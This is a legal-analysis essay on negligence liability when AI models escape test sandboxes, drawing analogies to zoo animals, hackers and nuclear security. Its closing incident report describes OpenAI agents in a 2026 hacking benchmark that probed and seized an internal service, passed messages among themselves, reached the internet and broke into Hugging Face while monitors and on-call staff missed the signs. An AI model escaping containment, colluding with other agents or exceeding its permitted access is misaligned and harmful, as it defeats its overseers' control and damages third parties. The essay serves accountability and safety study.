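Two California cases deal with a custodian or therapist who knows that someone is dangerous but may not know to whom. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a woman the psychologist could easily have identified. Campus police held him briefly and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, and he killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person, which may include warning them.

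In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a young offender to his mother, although it knew he had threatened to kill a child in the neighbourhood. He killed a five-year-old boy within a day. The California Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn the local parents, the police or his mother, because he had not said which child he would kill. It doubted that a general warning would have done much good. State law separately gave the county immunity for the decision to release him.

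Before a test, a developer knows no more than the county did about who the victim might be. *Thompson* therefore suggests that the developer does not have to warn everyone on the internet about the test. The case is much less useful on containment, because a secure sandbox protects people whether or not anyone can identify them, and a private company does not have the county's immunity.

Once the developer's records show which company the model is attacking, the case is closer to *Tarasoff*, and the developer would find it hard to defend staying silent. The therapist's duty also covered dangers the therapist should have known about, so a developer that took days to read its records might not be able to use its ignorance as a defense.

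### People whom liability does not deter

In *The Free Radicals of Tort* (2004), the law professor Mark Grady offers an economic explanation of when courts excuse the first wrongdoer. His "free radicals" are people whom the threat of a lawsuit does not deter, such as children, people with serious mental illness, anonymous criminals and people with no money to pay damages. If the intervening actor is an ordinary responsible adult, courts tend to put the loss on that person, partly to preserve his or her full incentive to be careful. Free radicals have hardly any such incentive to preserve, so courts are more willing to make the person who encouraged them pay.

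An AI system fits most of this description. It has no money and nobody can sue it, so excusing the developer would not make the model more careful. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) draws a related conclusion from the economics of delegation. Incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual ways of controlling human agents, may not work on AI agents that make decisions nobody can interpret, at great speed and scale.

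The comparison is imperfect because a developer can alter a model's behaviour by further training, though not reliably, while a school cannot quickly change a child's character. This strengthens the case for holding the developer liable, since it has more influence over its free radical than most defendants have over theirs. The comparison works less well when an outsider tells a released model to attack somebody, because the threat of a lawsuit might deter that outsider and a court could reasonably want to preserve that threat.

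The squatters in *Lamb* and the vandals in *Littlewoods* were free radicals too, but the defendants still won. Under Grady's theory, which is about American decisions, the presence of a free radical is not enough for liability. Liability also depends on how much the defendant encouraged the behaviour and whether the opportunity was scarce. In *Lamb*, London had plenty of other empty houses for squatters, and the council had not encouraged anybody to break in. A developer that sets a model to find and exploit software flaws has strongly encouraged the behaviour, even if it meant the model to stay inside the sandbox.

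### Tool, agent or independent actor

All these precedents are about people, so a court may have to decide whether a model's conduct is an "act" in the same sense. The answer could matter because, under the approach in Lord Reid's speech, if a deliberate human act is one of the links between the carelessness and the damage, the claimant has to show that the act was very likely. If every link is inanimate, the claimant has to show only that the kind of damage was foreseeable.

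The claimant does best if the model is a tool, because then there is no intervening act. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *Artificial intelligence* (2025), took this view of AI systems and quoted a Canadian decision about Air Canada's chatbot. The chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called that "a remarkable submission" and made the airline pay. That was an easy case, because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and was talking to the airline's customer. An escaped model is a harder case, because it has gone somewhere its developer tried to keep it from going.

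The law of agency could also apply. Employers generally have to pay for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. But legal agency requires the agent to agree to act for the principal and under its control, and it is hard to say that a model agrees to anything. The Assembly committee asks whether the owners of a rogue AI will claim that it acted outside the scope of its duties. That defence would be weak if the model attacked a stranger to finish its assigned test, since employers often have to pay when an employee does an authorised job in a forbidden way. A court would also have to decide when a model, as distinct from its developer, had done wrong. Ramakrishnan prefers ordinary negligence to this kind of vicarious liability.

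Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, argues that AI agents have become actors in society rather than mere tools, but that the law does not treat them as persons or as capable of acting. In criminal law, which is Krook's subject, this can leave nobody responsible for a harm, because most crimes require a guilty mind. The gap is smaller in negligence law, because a claimant can sue over the developer's own carelessness. If a court did treat a model as an independent actor, the developer could invoke the "very likely" test. But if the claimant had shown that the containment was careless, the developer would probably still lose in an American court that followed section 449.

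Lord Diplock described another possibility, which seems closer to the facts. He distinguished acts by responsible adults from acts by people whom the law does not hold responsible, such as a four-year-old who ran out of a school into the road and caused a driver to crash. Although the child's running was an act, the House of Lords had held the local council liable for failing to take reasonable care to keep the gate shut. A court could treat a model as it would the child, without deciding whether the model has intentions.

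### California's ban on blaming the AI

Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code applies to defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm, and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*. Subdivision (b) bars them from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Under subdivision (c), they can still raise "any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and present evidence about the comparative fault of "any other person or entity".

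Subdivision (c) was a late addition. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a June analysis of the bill, records an objection by two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce. They feared that courts would exclude any evidence about an AI system, even if it was relevant to causation, foreseeability or other parties' fault. The committee answered that claimants would still have to prove every element of their case and that defendants could still offer evidence in reply. The California Legislature amended the bill on 2 September, and the wording of subdivision (c) closely follows the objection.

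An earlier legislative analysis, which the Assembly committee quoted, described the bill as an attempt to rule out arguments that an AI had acted unforeseeably. The final text allows evidence on foreseeability, so a court should be careful about relying on that description.

A developer in California therefore cannot argue that it owes nothing because the model acted on its own, but it can argue that no reasonable developer would have expected a model to get through this sandbox. The line between these arguments is unclear, since a superseding cause is usually one that the defendant could not have foreseen. A court could read subdivision (b) as barring any argument that the model was a superseding cause, or only arguments that rest on the model's autonomy. The narrower reading leaves more room for subdivision (c) and seems more likely to prevail.

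The ban may change few results. The Senate committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with the autonomy defence, and section 449 would defeat it in most containment cases anyway. The ban may mainly save claimants the cost of arguing about the defence.

### How much the developer had to foresee

Defendants can still contest foreseeability, so the outcome depends heavily on how the court describes what the developer should have foreseen. The injured firm will argue that the developer should have foreseen that a model might escape and attack someone, while the developer will argue that nobody could have known this model would use this unknown flaw in this piece of software. Both descriptions are accurate, but the firm has a much stronger case if the court adopts the general one.

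Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, explains that American courts treat foreseeability differently at each stage of a negligence case. Courts in some states, including Arizona and Wisconsin, do not consider it when deciding whether the defendant owed a duty. Courts in others, such as New York, examine it closely on the particular facts, so a judge may dismiss a claim before a jury hears it. When deciding whether the defendant breached a duty, courts generally do not require the defendant to have foreseen the exact injury. If two friends drive home equally drunk, and one hits a mailbox while the other kills two teenagers, they were equally negligent. At the last stage, proximate cause, juries consider how closely the specific injury is connected to the carelessness, and a claimant can lose because the harm came about through an unexpected chain of events.

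Abungu wants courts to use broad categories at the duty stage, treating it as foreseeable that an autonomous AI agent may injure people through misuse, malfunction or misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended). Juries would still consider the detailed facts when deciding breach and proximate cause. Abungu argues that developers choose designs that perform well but are hard to predict, and should not escape a lawsuit because of that unpredictability.

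One objection is that liability for unforeseeable harm cannot make anyone more careful, because people cannot guard against what they cannot anticipate. Abungu replies that such liability may still encourage general precautions, such as more transparent models, and help injured people get compensation. This reply is stronger for containment than for most uses of AI, because a developer can limit what a model could reach through a flaw nobody has found, watch what the model does, and be ready to stop it.

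That suggests choosing between the two descriptions by looking at the precaution the claimant says was missing. If the claimant says the developer failed to fix a particular flaw, the developer should lose only if it could have known about that flaw. If the claimant says nobody was watching the model, it should be enough that the developer could foresee some kind of escape. This is consistent with section 34 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, because what made it careless to leave the model unwatched was the general risk of escape.

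Lord Reid relied on a Scottish case from 1889, *Scott's Trustees v Moss*. A promoter had advertised that a balloon would come down at a recreation ground. It landed on a nearby farm instead, and the crowd broke down the fences and trampled the crops. The promoter could not easily have foreseen which field the balloon would land in, but farmland surrounded the recreation ground, so he could have foreseen that it would land in some field, and the court allowed the claim to go ahead. The position is similar when a test is meant to show whether a model can find software flaws, because the testers can foresee that it may find one even if they cannot easily foresee which.

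However, Abungu's proposal would not directly help most victims of escapes so far, because it covers only personal injury. It also leaves the law of proximate cause unchanged, so a developer could still argue that the chain of events was unexpected. That argument would be strongest if a model with no known hacking ability broke out during, say, a translation test. Knowing only that a model might get out could then be too vague to count as foresight, at least if no similar model had done it before.

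### Careless victims and flawed software

A developer can also argue that the victim should bear part of the loss. Under section 1714(a) of the Civil Code, people are responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, except to the extent that victims brought the injury on themselves. Courts now reduce a victim's damages in proportion to the victim's share of the fault. If an escaped model broke into a firm through a flaw, and the firm had ignored an available patch for a year, the firm could lose part of its claim. If the model used a zero-day vulnerability, the firm would have had no patch to install, but it might still be at fault for ignoring its own alarms.

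A claimant's poor computer security is unlikely to excuse the developer completely. Section 19 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* covers misconduct by the claimant as well as by third parties, and a developer can easily foresee that some computers are badly protected.

Under traditional California law, as the Court of Appeal described it in *Henry v. Superior Court* (2008), a person who causes an injury is also liable for harm from later negligent medical treatment, provided the victim took reasonable care in getting that treatment. By analogy, if an escaped AI system damaged a firm's systems and the firm hired a reputable contractor to restore them, the firm could claim from the developer for any further damage the contractor caused.

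The maker of the flawed software is another possible defendant. All large programs have flaws, so a flaw does not prove that the maker was careless, but a jury might find that ordinary testing would have revealed it. A claimant in California could once collect all damages from any one wrongdoer, under what section 1431.1 of the Civil Code calls "the deep pocket rule". Voters restricted this rule, but only for non-economic damages, such as pain or injury to reputation, according to the law firm Shouse Law. The rule still covers economic damages such as repair costs and lost business, which are most of what an attacked company is likely to claim.

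Suppose an escape causes $10 million of economic loss, and a jury puts 70% of the fault on the developer, 20% on the software's maker and 10% on the victim. The victim's damages fall to $9 million. The victim can collect all of that from the developer, which then has to seek $2 million from the maker. If the maker was not negligent, the developer has no one to seek a contribution from.

A developer might also ask the jury to assign some of the fault to the model, arguing that it is an "entity" under subdivision (c). This argument would probably fail. In *Richards v. Owens-Illinois, Inc.* (1997), the California Supreme Court refused to let an asbestos company shift part of the blame to tobacco companies, because a statute then in force meant that the tobacco companies were not legally at fault. A model is not legally at fault either, because the law does not treat it as a person.

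## Existing rules for animals, hackers and armed attackers

The court decisions about custodians help settle who pays after an escape, but they don't settle how strong the barrier should have been. Legislatures, regulators and industry bodies have had to answer that question for zoo animals, computer hackers and people who might attack a nuclear plant. These animals and people can all look for a weak point.

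### Wild animals

The Judicial Council of California's standard jury instruction, *CACI No. 461. Strict Liability for Injury Caused by Wild Animal* (2024), makes keepers of wild animals responsible for the harm their animals cause, "no matter how carefully they guard or restrain" them. A claimant has to prove only that the defendant kept the animal and that the animal was a substantial factor in causing the harm. Section 22 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, reproduced in Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability*, defines a wild animal as one belonging to a category that people have not generally domesticated and that is likely to injure someone unless restrained. A tiger therefore counts even if it has never hurt anybody. The California Supreme Court explained in 1955 that the liability comes from keeping such an animal while knowing its nature, so how it is kept does not matter.

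Even under strict liability, victims who knowingly bring an injury on themselves may recover less or nothing. Courts have also more often held government zoos liable only for negligence, according to a 1989 research memo in the Alaska Legislature's *House Committee Report*. Alaska's only zoo was private, and a court had held it strictly liable after a reindeer gored a man who entered its cage without waiting for the director. The zoo then had to pay over $50,000 a year for insurance and asked the legislature for help. According to PocketLaw's *Civil liability of zoos*, the present statute lets an Alaskan zoo avoid strict liability if the animal was in its normal place of confinement and the zoo met other conditions, such as putting up warning signs. Strict liability still applies if the animal has escaped.

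Strict liability gives a zoo a reason to build a good wall, but it does not specify how high the wall should be. Advice on height comes from other sources, and it did little good in San Francisco.

On 25 December 2007 a Siberian tiger escaped its enclosure at the San Francisco Zoo, killed a 17-year-old visitor and injured two of his friends. The wall was about 12.5 feet high. The Association of Zoos and Aquariums, the main American accrediting body, recommended at least 16.4 feet, according to Deseret News' *Zoo director says wall around the tiger enclosure was lower* (2007). The day after the attack, the zoo's director said the wall was 18 feet high, then corrected the figure a day later. Fagan, Vega and Rubenstein (2007), in *S.F. zoo attack; facility below standard*, counted at least five different measurements from the zoo in two days, so it seems nobody in charge knew how high the wall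 was.

The association had inspected the zoo in 2004 and, according to zoo officials, raised no objection to the big-cat enclosures. The zoo did lose its accreditation in January 2005 over operational and maintenance problems, the Sun Journal reported, and regained it in March 2006 after correcting them. But the director said that the association had never noted any deficiency in the wall. The Vindicator's *Zoo wall lower than recommended* reported that an association spokesman later called the recommended height just a guideline. So although passing the inspection was fair evidence that the zoo had fixed its maintenance problems, it was almost no evidence that the enclosure could hold a tiger.

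No other tiger had left the zoo's enclosure in more than 65 years, according to CBS News' *Documents*, a 2011 report on the federal investigation. But those years may have included very few serious attempts. The federal investigator could not imagine a tiger trying to jump out unless somebody had provoked it (the two surviving victims denied doing so). An animal trainer quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Zookeepers attempt tough balancing act* said that zoo animals usually do not escape unless they are highly motivated. A sandbox's clean record is likewise weak evidence that it is secure unless it has withstood many serious escape attempts.

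The zoo had also been warned a year earlier, when the same tiger mauled a keeper by reaching under the bars of its cage. California's workplace safety agency fined the zoo $18,000, and the zoo added steel mesh and a feeding chute. These precautions addressed that kind of attack, and the zoo left the wall as it was. The director had seen the same pattern when he ran the Los Angeles Zoo. He said in 2000 that the walls there were raised a little higher every time a gorilla escaped.

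No court decided whether San Francisco had been careless, because the victims settled (the two survivors for a reported $900,000). In a negligence case, the zoo could have reasonably argued that nobody expected such a jump. A tiger expert at the Smithsonian's zoo, who had not seen the enclosure, doubted that a tiger could jump even 12.5 feet. The victims would have cited the association's guideline and an unnamed former employee who, according to the survivors' lawyer, had seen a tiger perched on the wall within the previous five years. The zoo said nobody there knew of such an event. Most of this argument would be unnecessary under strict liability.

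CBS News described the recommended height as a federal standard, but the federal rule on public barriers only requires enough distance or barriers to keep animals and visitors safe. The USDA Office of Inspector General's *Follow-Up to Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service's Controls Over Licensing* (2021) describes a 2010 audit that found one barrier so close to a cougar's enclosure that a visitor could put a hand inside, and another that was just a plastic chain, as low as a foot off the ground. Federal inspectors took no action on either, and officials said the vague rule made it hard to judge whether a barrier was good enough. The agency had also been unaware of some escapes because exhibitors did not have to report them.

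The agency agreed to define a sufficient barrier and require reports of escapes. It finished an economic analysis in January 2014, did nothing for five years, and dropped the plan in 2019 without recording why. The auditors wanted the reports because an inspector who knows how one animal got out can look for the same flaw elsewhere. An industry body could share this information instead, but the zoo association's full report on the San Francisco escape stayed confidential, according to Fox News' *Report Calls Response to Tiger Attack 'Impressive,' But Cites Missteps*.

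### Hackers

Hackers are closer to a contained model than tigers are, because they search on purpose, share what they find and come back. Here the law usually asks for "reasonable" security. The Sedona Conference, a non-profit legal research institute, tried to give that word a definite meaning in the Sedona Conference's *Commentary on a Reasonable Security Test* (2021). It adapts Hand's formula to compare the security a firm had with the security it could have had. A firm's security is unreasonable if

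B₂ − B₁ < (P × H)₁ − (P × H)₂.

B and P mean the same as in Hand's formula, and H replaces L as the size of the harm. The subscript 1 stands for the firm's existing measures and 2 for the alternative. Under this formula, the firm should have added a control if it would have cost less than the expected harm it would have removed.

Suppose a firm spends $300,000 a year on security and has a 4% chance each year of a breach that would do $5 million of harm. Its expected harm is $200,000 a year. A stricter login check would raise its yearly costs to $360,000, including lost staff time, and cut the chance of a breach to 1%, which would reduce expected harm to $50,000. The check would cost an extra $60,000 and prevent $150,000 of expected harm, so it would be unreasonable for the firm not to add it.

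That calculation assumes that hackers who meet the new check give up. Suppose many of them turn to a supplier's connection, so that the chance of a breach falls only to 3%. The check then reduces expected harm by $50,000 but costs $60,000, so the test does not require it. But if the firm could also restrict the supplier's connection for another $40,000, and the two controls together cut the chance to 1%, they would reduce expected harm by $150,000 at a cost of $100,000. The Sedona Conference's wording covers "one or more additional or different controls", so a court can judge the pair together. This matters with an adversary because a defendant could otherwise dismiss every precaution by pointing out, correctly, that the adversary would have gone around it.

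The test counts burdens and benefits to everyone, including any new dangers a control brings. For instance, encrypting the traffic between two computers protects the data but can also hide an attack from the people watching for one. The test depends on what the firm knew or could reasonably have known at the time, and a well-designed control does not help a firm that installed it badly. A firm that ignored a control customary in its industry has to justify itself, but a firm that followed the custom may still lose. The Sedona Conference says that security specialists have established methods for estimating probability, in response to the possible objection that a court can get any answer it likes by choosing the right one.

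The test is a proposal, not law, but a federal appeals court had already described something similar. In the Third Circuit's *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, accused a hotel company of unfair practices. Hackers had broken into the company's systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and taken payment card details from more than 619,000 customers, which led to at least $10.6 million of fraud. The FTC alleged that the company stored card details in readable text, allowed easily guessed passwords and, after the first intrusion, failed to watch for the hackers' malware. The company allegedly took two months to notice the second intrusion, and did so only because customers complained.

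Wyndham argued that nobody had told it what security the law required. The court answered that the statute called for a cost-benefit analysis, and let the case go ahead. According to the National Law Review's *Third Circuit Upholds FTC's Data Security Authority in FTC v. Wyndham*, the court thought Wyndham was on notice after the second intrusion, at the latest, that its security might fail such an analysis. A developer whose models have escaped twice would be in much the same position. But the court was ruling on allegations, so *Wyndham* does not establish how much security would have been enough.

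Three years later, in *Dittman v. UPMC*, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court let employees sue their employer for negligence over a data breach, after two lower courts had rejected the claim. Criminals had stolen the personal and financial details of 62,000 current and former employees of UPMC, a medical centre, according to the Hunton Privacy Blog's *Supreme Court of Pennsylvania Ruling on Common Law Duty to Protect* (2018). The court held that UPMC owed its employees reasonable care because it had collected their data and kept it on a computer system connected to the internet, allegedly without adequate protection. The court also rejected the argument that the criminals' acts removed this duty, as Fenwick's *Pennsylvania High Court's Dittman Ruling Makes It Harder to Dismiss Data Breach* explains. Section 449 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* applies the same rule to thieves and unlocked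 doors. Courts elsewhere have been less willing to recognise a duty to protect personal data, and the Sedona Conference cites decisions against such a duty from Illinois and Georgia.

A claimant who establishes a duty still has to prove what reasonable security would have been. In *Silverpop Systems v. Leading Market Technologies* (2016), a company sued its hacked service provider and lost because it offered no evidence of the standard that firms in that industry ordinarily met. The Federal Trade Commission had similar trouble in *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), where a federal appeals court threw out its order telling a laboratory to adopt "reasonable" security, because the order was too vague to obey or enforce. Few firms outside the leading AI developers know how those developers build their sandboxes, so a claimant suing after an escape could easily lose, as the one in *Silverpop* did, for lack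 of evidence of industry practice.

Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 deals with the vagueness by giving firms breached by hackers a defence to negligence claims about their security. To qualify, a firm must have had a written security programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Adopting a framework is voluntary, and firms have a year to catch up when its publisher revises it. A similar defence for AI developers would give them certainty and an incentive to put their security programmes in writing, but its value would depend on the quality of the framework. A year to catch up would also be very generous if the models changed every few months.

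### Armed attackers

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules for nuclear plants begin with a description of the attacker, called a design basis threat. According to the commission's *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule*, plants must be able to defend against that attacker "with high assurance".

The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope* contains two of these descriptions, one for sabotage and one for theft of nuclear material, and they are nearly identical. The attackers are well trained, dedicated and "willing to kill or be killed", and they may come as one group or as several at different entry points. They have automatic weapons and explosives and know which equipment to target. They may have help from an insider, who might only supply information or might disable alarms and join the attack. The plant must also prepare for vehicle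 bombs on land and water, a threat from its own staff and a cyber attack. The regulation does not state how many attackers to expect, and the Commission keeps such details from the public.

Plants then have to show that their defences work against people trying to get past them. In 2005 Congress required the Commission to hold mock attacks at least once every three years. A trained team with simulated weapons tries to reach vital equipment while the plant's guards try to stop it. The exercise is artificial, since the guards know roughly when it will happen and no one taking part is really willing to die. But it would expose a flaw equivalent to a wall four feet too low much sooner than an inspector with a checklist would. Congress also told the Commission to guard against conflicts of interest in these exercises. The same concern applies when a developer's own staff attack its sandbox and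 report that it held.

Another regulation, 10 CFR 50.13, excuses plant owners from building defences specifically against attacks by an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or another person. National defence is the government's job, and a private guard force cannot be expected to stop an army. It is hard to decide which attacks fall under this exemption, and critics have complained that the Commission bases the threat that plants must defend against partly on what guards can handle instead of on what attackers can do.

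Owners may still have to limit the damage from an attack that they have no duty to prevent. Section 73.1 does not mention attacks from the air, but the Commission adopted a rule in March 2009 that requires reactor owners to prepare procedures for specific aircraft threats, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014). The rule also covers ways of limiting the damage from fire.

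| | Wild animals | Hackers | Armed attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed adversary | Any member of a dangerous species, however tame | Any attack the firm knew of or could reasonably have known of | The attackers described in the regulation |
| Who writes the requirement | Courts and legislatures impose liability; an accrediting body recommends wall heights | Courts and the FTC, case by case; in Ohio, the publishers of frameworks | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
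| Who tests the defence | Inspectors who look at the enclosure | Often no outsider until after a breach | Mock attackers, at least every three years |
| If the adversary is stronger than assumed | The keeper still pays, though a public zoo may not | A firm with reasonable security is not negligent, and the victims bear the loss | The plant has not broken the rule, and defence is up to the government |

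### Writing a design basis threat for a model

A regulator could borrow the nuclear approach for contained models by writing a description of the threat that developers must defend against. It might describe a model that can find unknown flaws in common software, runs as a thousand copies for two weeks, carries what it learns from one run to the next, and has information about how its sandbox works. The model might also have inside help from another model, such as one that staff use as a monitor. The developer would have to prevent this model from reaching outside computers and, if that failed, stop it within an hour. A red team independent of the developer would play the part of the model.

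This would help a court describe what the developer should have foreseen. If the written description of the threat includes unknown flaws, a developer cannot excuse itself by saying it did not know about the particular flaw its model used. It would also give claimants the evidence of a standard that was missing in *Silverpop*.

The exclusion for enemy states should not carry over in the same form. A nuclear plant's operator cannot control who attacks it, and the armed forces are supposed to step in when an attack is too strong for the plant's guards. An AI developer decides how capable a model to build and whether to run it, and has no similar backup if the model defeats the sandbox. If the model turns out to be stronger than the threat described in writing, the developer should have to stop the test. An exclusion would make more sense if a foreign intelligence service broke in and let the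 model out.

The obvious objection is that the description would soon be out of date. A model can gain new abilities over a few weeks of training, whereas what a group of people can do with rifles and explosives changes slowly. The Commission has had design basis threats in its regulations since 1979 and revises them from time to time. The Department of Agriculture spent nine years trying and failing to define a barrier for cougars, even though their jumping ability did not change. The FTC made a similar point about ordinary data security in 2014, writing that "no one static standard can assure appropriate security".

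A regulator could reduce this problem by making the written threat expire when the model's measured ability passes a set level, instead of on a date. Suppose the written threat assumes a model that can solve 30% of a set of difficult break-in exercises. The developer measures each new version during training. Once a version scores above 30%, the old approval lapses immediately, without the grace period that Ohio's rule allows. The developer then has to test the sandbox against a stronger mock attacker before running anything else in it.

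This is better than a fixed description, but it depends on measuring the model correctly, and OpenAI seems to have underestimated its models before they attacked Hugging Face. Testing how well a model breaks into things also means running it in a sandbox that may not be strong enough, so the first tests of a new version would need a more isolated environment than later ones. Finding a good enough mock attacker is harder still. The Commission can recruit people about as skilled as the attackers it worries about, but the only attacker as good as the newest model may be that model itself, and a red team that relies on an older one would test the sandbox against a weaker attacker.

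Courts could still use an outdated threat to judge a sandbox if they treated it the way the Sedona Conference treats industry custom. A developer whose sandbox could not stop last year's threat would struggle to show reasonable care. If the sandbox could stop it, the developer would still have to show that this year's model was not much stronger.

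## Incident report: OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

OpenAI, Hugging Face and a group of outside researchers have published accounts of the July 2026 attack. Readers can use these accounts together to follow what OpenAI knew at each stage and consider whether it took reasonable care.

The models were attempting ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises that measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran them as agents, meaning copies of a model that each work on a task with software tools. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 95% of the attacking agents ran an unreleased research model and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to customers. The sandbox had no direct internet connection, but the agents could fetch software packages from a shared internal service.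 They escaped the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face by combining previously unknown flaws in supporting software with login details that other people had left exposed online.

Most of the dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date (2026) | What the models did | What OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Tried to break into the shared service during training, then used it to leave each other messages | Reported no response |
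| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | A team noticed the messages and some of the internet access at about this time |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the service and probed the internal network | Traced an alert to an ExploitGym run and let the run continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Found the compromise and took the service offline |
| 6–7 July | | Rebuilt the service, blocked the known flaw and resumed tests |
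| 8 July | Reached the internet again | Did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 16–17 July | | Learned of Hugging Face's announcement and asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | Received an alert and began stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | | Connected its models with the attack, told Hugging Face, then told the public |

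### What Hugging Face suffered

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took passwords and keys for the company's databases, internal messaging and cloud accounts, along with a limited amount of private data. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

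Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. The company still had to rebuild the compromised machines, replace its credentials and hire forensic specialists, and it reported the attack to law enforcement. The harm element of negligence therefore looks satisfied. Most of the loss is the purely economic cost of cleaning up, but the exception for data breaches should help Hugging Face.

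In an update to its first statement, OpenAI reported that the models had also entered four accounts on four other services during the attack. The models used one to relay their traffic and another to store data.

The damage could easily have been greater. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents, including those coordinating the attack, stopped at about the same moment early on 12 July, and think some outside process probably killed them. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so it presumably did not stop the agents on purpose. A court estimating L should not assume that the harm Hugging Face suffered was the most that could have been expected.

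### Warnings in May and June

The incident began on 8 May, when an agent in a faulty training exercise received a task that depended on files it could not reach. After a long search for a solution, it tried to break into the shared service and failed. Four days later, another agent that was missing a file left a note in the service asking other agents for it. Others found notes there and added their own. By 26 May, some had reached the internet, partly by using what they had learned from one another.

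OpenAI has reported no serious harm from these events, so they count as a near miss. Unlike the cinema's owner in *Littlewoods*, OpenAI can't argue that it knew of no earlier trouble, because one of its teams saw both the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. Courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work. Even if a court did not, a claimant could argue that a reasonable developer would have had a way to get this news to the people who decided whether to run the next test.

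OpenAI's later investigation found that on 26 May, agents doing unrelated work had found six exposed logins belonging to Hugging Face users and used them to create a repository there. This was even closer to the eventual harm, so it helps show that such harm was predictable. But OpenAI has no evidence linking it to the July attack, and its report does not suggest that anyone noticed at the time, which makes it much weaker proof of notice than what the team saw.

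The 27 June alert is harder for OpenAI to explain. A security tool had detected agents probing the internal network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the service to exchange messages and to get into the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. They apparently did not know that agents had taken administrator control of the service the day before. OpenAI discovered this only on 5 July, after the service had collapsed.

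Under Hand's formula, the burden of pausing one test was probably a few days' delay, and staff no longer had to guess at the chance of trouble, because the agents were already somewhere they should not have been. OpenAI has not explained the decision. Perhaps the staff thought that probing a network was a normal part of a hacking test. That would make the mistake understandable, but it is also a good reason not to leave the decision to whoever is on call.

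OpenAI has a better answer on causation. If staff had stopped the run on 27 June, they would probably have found the compromise, repaired the service and restarted the run. They did this a week later, and it didn't contain the models. A claimant who relied on the June decision alone might therefore fail to prove that stopping the run would have protected Hugging Face.

### The restart on 7 July

The decision to resume testing is easier for the claimant to challenge. By then OpenAI had rebuilt the service, withdrawn the agents' credentials, blocked the known flaw and reported it to the software's maker. But these steps mostly repaired software, and the agents' behaviour was the larger problem. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. The on-call staff had identified the messages ten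 days before the restart, and a separate team had seen them in May.

The rebuild erased the messages but could not undo the effects of training on the research model, which had been in training while the messages and the internet access were available. OpenAI later found that probing out of bounds had increased during one of the training runs behind this model, and that the training had sometimes rewarded it.

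According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI then launched at least tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. The earliest run they examined began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and OpenAI's log records the first successful contact with the internet at 00:06. The repaired barrier seems to have held for only a few hours, though other tests may have started earlier in the day.

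A more cautious developer could have restarted with a few hundred agents and assigned someone to watch for outside connections. These precautions would have taken few resources, and there was time for them to work, because the models were on the internet for about three days before they got into Hugging Face. OpenAI has come close to conceding this, estimating that the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

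That estimate helps a claimant argue but-for causation, though a court should discount it somewhat because OpenAI improved the system using what it learned from the attack. The version available in early July might have missed more. An alert also has to lead someone to stop the test, and the 27 June alert did not.

### OpenAI's defence

In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI described a "highly isolated" test environment, a previously unknown flaw, and an "unprecedented cyber incident", each of which could support a defence.

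The tests ran in separate sandboxes without direct internet access, and on 9 July the network controls blocked at least one agent's attempt to get out before that agent found another way. But the agents could all reach the same internal service, and that service could reach the internet. This resembles the earlier example of two layers that depend on the same software. In August OpenAI wrote that each security goal needs several independent controls.

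The flaw was also unknown, and whether a developer must foresee an unknown flaw depends on how generally a court describes the risk. OpenAI's models had already exploited two other weaknesses in the same service, and OpenAI knew about at least one of them when it restarted the tests. It could not have known where the next weakness was, but it had good reason to think that there was one and that these models would look for it.

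The event was partly unprecedented. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking somebody without authorisation, and nobody seems to have described an earlier one on this scale. Its technical report also attributes the event to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. But all of these had appeared together in May, on a smaller scale, and a team had seen some of the results.

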